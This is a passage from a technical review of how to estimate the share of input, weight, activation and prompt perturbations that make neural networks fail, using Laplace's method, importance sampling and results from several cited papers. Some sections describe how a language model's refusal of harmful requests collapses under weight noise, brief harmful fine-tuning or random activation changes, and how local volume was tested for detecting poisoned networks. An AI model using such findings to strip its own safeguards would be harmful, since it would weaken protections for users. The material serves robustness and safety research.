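Importance sampling draws perturbations mostly where failures are likely and gives each a weight to compensate. Laplace's method supplies a natural place to draw them, namely the Gaussian centred on δ* with covariance (βH)⁻¹. At the matching value β = d/(2h), a typical draw lands close to the surface of the failure ellipsoid, which is also where most of the ellipsoid's volume is. Mixing in a share α of draws from μ covers the rest of Δ. In terms of densities, the combined distribution is

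q(δ) = (1 − α) × Gaussian(δ) + α μ(δ),

and the estimate of p is the average of

w(δ) = μ(δ)/q(δ)

over all N draws, with zero in place of w for every draw that isn't a failure. The average is unbiased because the factor q in the sampling cancels the q in the weight. This is true even if H is wrong or the loss is far from quadratic. The mixture also prevents any weight from exceeding 1/α.

A bad Gaussian still makes the estimate noisy. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension, and how poorly depends on the quality of H. Suppose that the loss is quadratic, the failure ellipsoid fits inside Δ, μ is uniform, d = 3,072 and α = 0.1. If H is exact, the number of draws needed for a given accuracy grows only as √d. If every curvature is too high by the same percentage, the calculation gives:

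| Error in the curvatures | Laplace estimate alone is too low by a factor of | Draws needed for a 10% error in p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,400 |
| 5% | 3 × 10³² | 34,000 |
| 10% | 4 × 10⁶³ | 7 million |
| 20% | 4 × 10¹²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

So sampling can correct an estimate that is wrong by 32 orders of magnitude with a few tens of thousands of runs, but it becomes impractical when the error is only somewhat larger. It also works well for the radial loss described earlier, where the ellipsoid estimate was 70 billion times too large. About 6,700 draws would reduce the error to 10%, because the Gaussian is nearly the right shape and only slightly too wide.

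Centring the noise on the nearest failure works similarly for Gaussian μ. With a flat boundary 5.54 standard deviations away, it needs about 700 draws, compared with nearly 7 billion for plain sampling.

The effective sample size is a simple warning sign. It is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where both sums run over the draws that fail. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of failures, and if one weight dominates, it is close to 1. The relative error of p is about one divided by its square root, so a 10% error needs an effective sample size of about 100. In the last row of the table, a run of 5,000 draws would usually give a value close to 1. If the curvatures were 20% too low instead, the Gaussian would be too wide and probably none of its draws would fail.

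A high effective sample size doesn't rule out a failing region that no draw has reached. Suppose that the region around δ* makes up a fraction 10⁻⁹ of the neighbourhood and an unknown region elsewhere makes up 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 draws and α = 0.1, about 1,000 draws come from μ, and the chance that any of them hits the unknown region is 0.1%. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the estimate is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low, and the effective sample size may still be high. In the remaining run, one draw with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 10⁻³, a thousand times too high. These errors cancel only in the average over many runs.

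It is therefore better to report both the weighted estimate for the known region and an upper limit for everything else. If n draws from μ produce no failures outside the known region, that limit is about 3/n at 95% confidence, so lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million draws. Using a separate Gaussian for each maximum the attacks find would reduce the chance of missing a vulnerable region, as would running multilevel splitting, which doesn't start from δ*.

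### A test that would validate the estimate

None of these experiments tests a Laplace estimate made at the worst perturbation. A test could use a network with smooth activations and a photograph whose worst perturbation, δ*, lies strictly inside Δ. It would restrict the perturbations to a k-dimensional subspace spanned by δ* and k − 1 random directions. δ* remains the worst perturbation in every such subspace, so k can vary without changing the peak. The curvature matrix shrinks to k by k, and random draws from the k-dimensional ball estimate the true vulnerable fraction.

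At k = 2 or 3, a dense sample would also show the shape of the failing region and any others nearby. k could then increase for as long as plain sampling remains feasible. If every semi-axis of the ellipsoid is 0.4 times the ball's radius and the ellipsoid fits inside the ball, the failing fraction is 0.4ᵏ. At k = 19, five billion draws, the number Webb and colleagues used on MNIST and CIFAR-10, would still produce about 137 failures. Once plain sampling is no longer feasible, multilevel splitting could replace it as the reference, provided the two had agreed at smaller k.

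The estimates should be compared using the logarithm of the fraction, and it is important to measure how the error in that logarithm grows with k. A 1% error in every semi-axis changes the fraction by only 21% at k = 19, but if the error kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 13 orders of magnitude at k = 3,072. It would therefore be misleading to test only up to 19 dimensions and report only that the estimates were "within 21%".

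The test should also cover many photographs and networks, and check whether the Laplace estimates rank the networks in the same order as the reference. It should compare this ranking with ones based on the depth h or the distance to the nearest failure, which take less computation. If those match the reference just as well, there is little reason to compute a Hessian. The test should include networks with ReLU units and photographs with several known failing regions, because the method is most likely to fail there.

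### What is a small fraction worth?

Webb and colleagues acknowledge that against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the fraction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, show how far apart the two kinds of robustness can be. Their benchmark covers 229 networks, 13 training methods and seven image collections. These are some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per input value:

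| Training | Accuracy without noise | Failing share, noise up to 0.03 | Failing share, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 29.5% | 0% |
| On gradient attacks | 83.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 46.3% |

Training on noise reduces the failing share but does not protect against AutoAttack. Training on attacks helps with both, which *PRBench* describes as getting robustness to noise "for free". Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to reduce the failing share.

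That conclusion depends on which images are counted. The failing shares cover only images that a network classifies correctly without noise, so they ignore the attack-trained network's lower accuracy. Multiplying each network's noise-free accuracy by its non-failing share gives its overall accuracy under noise. With noise of up to 0.03, this is about 93% for the standard network and 84% for the attack-trained network. With noise of up to 0.12, the figures are 45% and 80%. Standard training is therefore the better choice here for someone who expects only weak random noise.

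The fraction also gives information that an attack doesn't. *PRBench* lists seven networks of this type, each trained on attacks by a different method. Ranking them by accuracy under AutoAttack and by failing share at 0.12 gives nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.68. The differences are small and there is only one network per method, so the negative correlation might not replicate, but doing well on one measure doesn't guarantee doing well on the other.

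Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk, so a manufacturer could set a limit on p. *Get Global Guarantees* objects that samples can't verify such a limit, and that the resulting claim is hard to interpret because one has to choose and justify both a tolerable fraction and a confidence level. Test accuracy has a sampling error too, so the need for a confidence level isn't a strong objection by itself. The number of samples is a bigger obstacle, since checking a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion for a single photograph.

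Extremely small fractions also stop mattering for random failures. A million cars that each process 30 images per second for a century would process about 10¹⁷ images. If p were 10⁻²⁰ for every image, the expected number of failures would be 0.001. Whether a Laplace estimate is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore makes no difference to the risk of random failures. The distinction could still be useful if it predicted how hard an attacker has to search. Han and colleagues suggest that a larger failing share makes errors easier to find, but note that the search method also matters. An attacker who can only guess at random needs about 1/p guesses, but one who can follow gradients may need far fewer.

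## What changes when weights or internal activations are perturbed?

The perturbation set Δ can also contain changes to a network's weights. When the input is perturbed, an attack searches for a high loss, and Laplace's method then estimates the failing region around the worst perturbation. Training minimises the loss, so trained weights usually lie near a minimum, and the method instead estimates the safe region around them. The vulnerable fraction p is then the share of Δ outside that safe region.

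### The safe ellipsoid

Let L be the loss of the unperturbed network, averaged over a set of inputs, and let d be the number of weights. The gradient is close to zero near a minimum, so a perturbation δ changes the loss to about L + ½δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian itself, without the minus sign that it needed at a maximum. For a threshold τ above L, the safe perturbations satisfy

½ δᵀHδ < τ − L.

They fill an ellipsoid centred on the trained weights, with semi-axes aᵢ = √(2(τ − L)/λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. If Δ is a ball of radius ε, μ is uniform and the ellipsoid fits inside the ball, then

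p ≈ 1 − (a₁/ε) × (a₂/ε) × … × (a_d/ε).

The ellipsoid extends outside the ball when its longest semi-axis, which corresponds to the smallest eigenvalue, exceeds ε. As with a failure ellipsoid, a few long axes cause little error as long as the average of the aᵢ² is well below ε². But the product is then usually so small that p is practically 1, so the formula works mainly for neighbourhoods in which almost every perturbation fails.

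Suppose d = 1,000, τ − L = 0.5, and half of the eigenvalues are 1 and the other half 0.01. The ellipsoid's semi-axes are then 1 and 10. At ε = 10 the ellipsoid fits inside the ball, and the safe share is 10^(−500). At ε = 3.16 the long axes extend beyond the ball, the product equals 1, and the formula gives p = 0, although almost every perturbation in the ball fails.

A random δ from the ball has a length close to ε and spreads it over all directions, so the loss rises by about ½ε²λ̄, where λ̄ is the average eigenvalue. If no few eigenvalues dominate the average, p jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 around

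ε = √(2(τ − L)/λ̄).

This radius is 1.41 in the example. The fraction of perturbations that fail rises from almost 0 at ε = 1.3 to almost 1 at ε = 1.5. The fraction at such radii depends on the trace of H rather than its determinant.

### Measuring volume along random directions

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure safe regions in weight space without assuming that they are ellipsoids. They compare the perturbed network's outputs with the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over a set of inputs. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats. The divergence is zero at the trained weights, so these weights minimise it exactly even if training stopped early. The safe region, or neighbourhood, consists of every point that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights with the divergence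 staying below the cutoff. Because any change in the outputs counts towards the divergence, a perturbation that corrects the network's mistakes can also leave the neighbourhood.

The "local volume" is the measure of this neighbourhood. It can be infinite under a uniform measure. For example, some pixels in a set of handwritten digits are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore mostly use the Gaussian distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a 1 in 10^(360,000,000) chance that a random draw from this distribution lands in the neighbourhood.

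To estimate the volume, they pick random directions u and search along each one for the distance r(u) at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. For a uniform measure, the volume is the average of r(u)^d over all directions times the volume of a ball of radius 1. For a Gaussian measure, they integrate the density along each line instead. The estimate is unbiased, but with realistic numbers of directions it is almost always far too low. In the example with 1,000 weights, r(u) is about 1.41 in a typical direction, while a ball with the ellipsoid's volume has a radius of 3.16. A typical estimate is therefore too low by a factor of about 10^352, because almost all of the volume comes from extremely rare directions along the long axes.

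Large overestimates are unlikely, because by Markov's inequality an unbiased, non-negative estimate has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being 1,000 times too high. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their results as lower bounds and, when two versions of the method disagree, trust the larger estimate.

The random-direction method uses curvature to stretch each direction by a matrix P with determinant 1, so that flatter directions come up more often, and then corrects the estimate for the stretching. If the neighbourhood were an exact ellipsoid, P proportional to H^(−1/2) would give the exact volume from a single direction. A poor P only makes the estimate noisier and usually lower, whereas an error in H directly changes the volume in a Laplace estimate.

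Scherlis and Belrose tested several choices of P on a network with 4,810 weights. The full Hessian of the divergence was hardly better than no stretching. Its diagonal and the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam training algorithm stores for each weight both worked much better. They found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the trained weights may not quite line up with the longest directions of the neighbourhood. Damping, a constant they added to the square root of each eigenvalue, may also have contributed. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about Laplace estimates in weight space, which depend on the same Hessian.

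### Poisoned networks

The main comparison used two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, both with the same variant of the ConvNeXt design and 3.4 million weights each. One was trained with an extra term that rewarded bad performance on a separate "poison" set of images. It still fitted its ordinary training data but did worse on new images.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without stretching. Neither measurement used the poison set, and the difference also appeared on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike. The poisoned network had the larger volume earlier in training, but its volume fell below the other network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its losses on the validation and poison sets diverged.

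Comparing two lower bounds doesn't prove that the volumes differ in the same way, because one bound could be looser than the other. The distances r(u) are more reliable than the volumes. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If behaviour stays changed beyond the cutoff, the share of random directions with r(u) below ε is therefore approximately p for a ball of radius ε. A few hundred directions are enough to measure this share unless it is very close to 0 or 1.

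The estimates' dependence on the cutoff also suggests that they mostly reflect typical directions. For both Pythia and ConvNeXt, the estimated volume grew roughly as the cutoff to the power d/2, as it would for an ellipsoid. Scherlis and Belrose note that research on singular models usually finds smaller exponents, and suggest that the KL divergence or the Gaussian measure may explain the difference.

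The estimator could produce the same exponent even if most directions in weight space are flat. Along a typical random line the divergence grows quadratically, so r(u) grows as the square root of the cutoff and r(u)^d as the cutoff to the power d/2. In the ConvNeXt experiment, most directions must be flat to second order because, with 1,024 images and ten classes, the Hessian of the divergence has rank at most 1,024 × 9 = 9,216, or 0.3% of the number of weights. Close to the trained weights, the divergence in the remaining directions grows at most as the fourth power of distance, which limits the true exponent at very small cutoffs to about d/4.

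Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They suggest checking them with Langevin sampling at a series of inverse temperatures. The average value of the cost function at each temperature gives the slope of log Z, and adding up the slopes gives log Z. EleutherAI, the research group where both worked, later became "more pessimistic" about using local volume to detect misaligned models or anomalous data, and had no plans to continue the work.

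### Basins in language models

Random noise in a large language model's weights often has no visible effect until it passes a certain strength, and then it destroys the model's abilities. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They added independent Gaussian noise to every weight and tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and the refusal of harmful requests.

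Qwen2.5-7B kept the same safety score with noise of up to 0.001 per weight, and the same knowledge and mathematics scores with up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger models tolerated more noise. Qwen2.5-32B had basins nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, while the 0.5B model had almost none.

The plots show one random direction per model. That would be weak evidence about billions of dimensions if directions differed much, but Chen and colleagues report nearly identical results in different directions. The average-eigenvalue formula predicts this when many eigenvalues contribute, because the loss then rises by almost the same amount for every random perturbation of a given length.

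They also calculated a confidence bound for the safety test with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact limits on a success probability from independent trials. From 100,000 samples, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of σ = 0.01 per weight. At a 90% success rate, the sampling error is about a quarter of a percentage point.

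The noise level is less certain. The paper's worked example gives σ = 0.003 for an average safety score of at least 0.9, but the appendix gives 0.03 for the same example. Both 0.01 and 0.03 are hard to reconcile with a model that can no longer program at 0.006. The most plausible value is 0.003, because the paper also gives the length of a typical noise vector as 251, which matches 0.003 × √(7 billion).

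A basin can have a sharp edge even if the loss does not, because each benchmark answer counts as either right or wrong, so the score can stay constant while the model's confidence falls. When Chen and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, the curve was smooth.

Their measurements for a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights make it possible to test the quadratic approximation. The table compares the measured rise in loss with a quadratic curve matched to the value at 0.010:

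| Noise per weight | Measured rise in loss | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.025 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The quadratic prediction fits small rises in loss but is about four times too low at a noise level of 0.030. If τ is 1 above the unperturbed loss, the quadratic curve puts the edge of the safe region at a noise level of 0.035, but the measured loss crosses τ at about 0.022. The curve therefore overestimates the tolerable noise level by about 60%. If the same error applied in every direction, the estimated safe volume would be too large by more than 26 million orders of magnitude.

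### The radius in the worst direction

As with inputs, a small vulnerable fraction in weight space gives little protection against a deliberately chosen change. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most harmful direction instead of drawing one at random, all scores collapsed at the smallest step they tested. A short fine-tuning run on harmful prompts moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights a distance of only 0.071, while typical noise at σ = 0.003 moves them 251. Moving the weights in the direction of such fine-tuning made safety collapse early, while other abilities survived.

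Chen and colleagues do derive a guarantee for every direction, using a theorem from randomized smoothing, which averages a model's score over noise. If the average score under Gaussian noise is s, then moving the weights by a distance r leaves the average at or above

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − r/σ).

This is the flat-boundary formula again. With s = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to one half at r = 0.0038, about 65,000 times shorter than a typical noise vector. The guarantee applies to the average over noisy copies of the model, not to the fine-tuned model without noise.

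Curvature gives a different safe radius. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, train language models to keep their safe behaviour under the worst small change to selected weights. They choose these weights with a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes safe from unsafe responses by the model's internal activations. In their experiments, changes to fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the increase in the worst-case loss. For changes to the selected weights, they estimate that behaviour stays safe up to a radius of about

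√(2(τ − L)/λmax),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian restricted to those weights. This is the shortest semi-axis of the safe ellipsoid. Replacing λmax with the average eigenvalue gives the radius at which random perturbations begin to fail, and replacing it with the geometric mean gives the radius of a ball with the ellipsoid's volume. In the example with 1,000 weights, the three radii are 1, 1.41 and 3.16.

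A single large eigenvalue can widen the gap between the worst-direction radius and the radius for random perturbations much further. If one of the eigenvalues of 1 rises to 100, the worst-direction radius falls to 0.1, but the radius for random perturbations falls only to 1.29. A random perturbation of length 0.5, five times the worst-direction radius, has about a 2 in a billion chance of failing. Halving every eigenvalue except the largest would then multiply the ellipsoid's volume by about 10^150 without changing the worst-direction radius.

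Yang and colleagues derive the radius by assuming a zero gradient and a quadratic loss. A nonzero gradient shortens the radius. With λmax = 100, τ − L = 0.5 and a gradient of length 5 along the most curved direction, the loss reaches τ at a distance of 0.062 instead of 0.1.

Their bound on how well the model generalises does initially use all the eigenvalues, through the term ½ log det(I + σ²H), where σ is the spread of a Gaussian over the selected weights. They then replace every eigenvalue with the largest one, λmax, to link the bound to the worst direction. In the example with one eigenvalue of 100 and σ = 1, this raises the term from 178 to 2,308. A training method can therefore reduce λmax, and with it the final bound, while the volume hardly changes.

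### Activations and inputs

A large safe region in weight space may suggest that a network is also robust to changes in its input. For a linear layer, changing the input by δ has exactly the same effect as some change to the weights. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to nonlinear networks and proves that low curvature in the last layer's weights gives some robustness close to an input, but not farther away.

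The paper's formula for last-layer curvature helps explain the limit. Like the input curvature of a ReLU network, this curvature is close to zero whenever the network is very confident, even if it is wrong. In the paper's experiments, attacks often moved images into large, flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. A failure with low curvature can therefore still be harmful, and a volume measured in weight space can't replace one measured in input space.

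Hidden activations, the numbers one layer passes to the next, are more like inputs than weights in this respect. Training adjusts the weights but does not put the activations for a particular prompt at a minimum of the loss, so the gradient with respect to them is usually not zero. The formulas for a worst perturbation on the surface of a ball therefore apply, and d is a few thousand for one layer at one position in the text.

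Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, measured how often random changes to activations made language models comply with harmful requests. They tested 12 models on 100 requests, making one random change per request at each intermediate layer. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, 89% of requests produced a failure in at least one of the 28 layers, and 45% did at the most vulnerable layer.

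The 89% figure shows that failures exist for most requests, but not how much volume they occupy. If p were only 8% at every layer and the outcomes were independent, 90% of requests would still fail at some layer. The failure rate at a single layer is closer to a volume measurement because it estimates p averaged over requests, provided that each request gets its own random draw. But a rate of 45% could mean that p is 45% for every request, or that it is 100% for 45% of requests and zero for the others. Measuring p for one request would take many draws at the same layer.

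The perturbations were also large. Gu and colleagues gave each one the same mean and standard deviation as the activations it changed, so the two had the same Euclidean length. A quadratic approximation around the unperturbed activations is unlikely to be accurate that far away.

### Edits to a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. One can replace a token with another but can't move it by a small amount, so the loss has no gradient or Hessian with respect to the prompt, and Laplace's method can't be used. The vulnerable fraction is still defined if μ gives a probability to each allowed edit. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 3 million ways to replace one token, and sampling can estimate how many of them cause a failure.

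To use the Laplace method on text, one would need a continuous relaxation, which replaces the discrete choices with points in a continuous space. The natural choice is the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The loss is differentiable there, so δ*, H and a volume are all defined. However, almost every point in that space corresponds to no text. A failing region could fill a tenth of a ball of embeddings and contain no real token, or fill a tiny part of it and contain several.

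Chen and colleagues face the same difficulty when they extend their guarantee from weights to prompts, and they call the result a heuristic. The extended guarantee covers replacements whose embeddings are very close together, such as a word with and without a leading space, but few replacements have so little effect. It also excludes edits that change how the text splits into tokens, such as unusual capitalisation. An estimate from embeddings could still suggest which replacements to test, but measuring the share of real edits that fail requires running the model on them.
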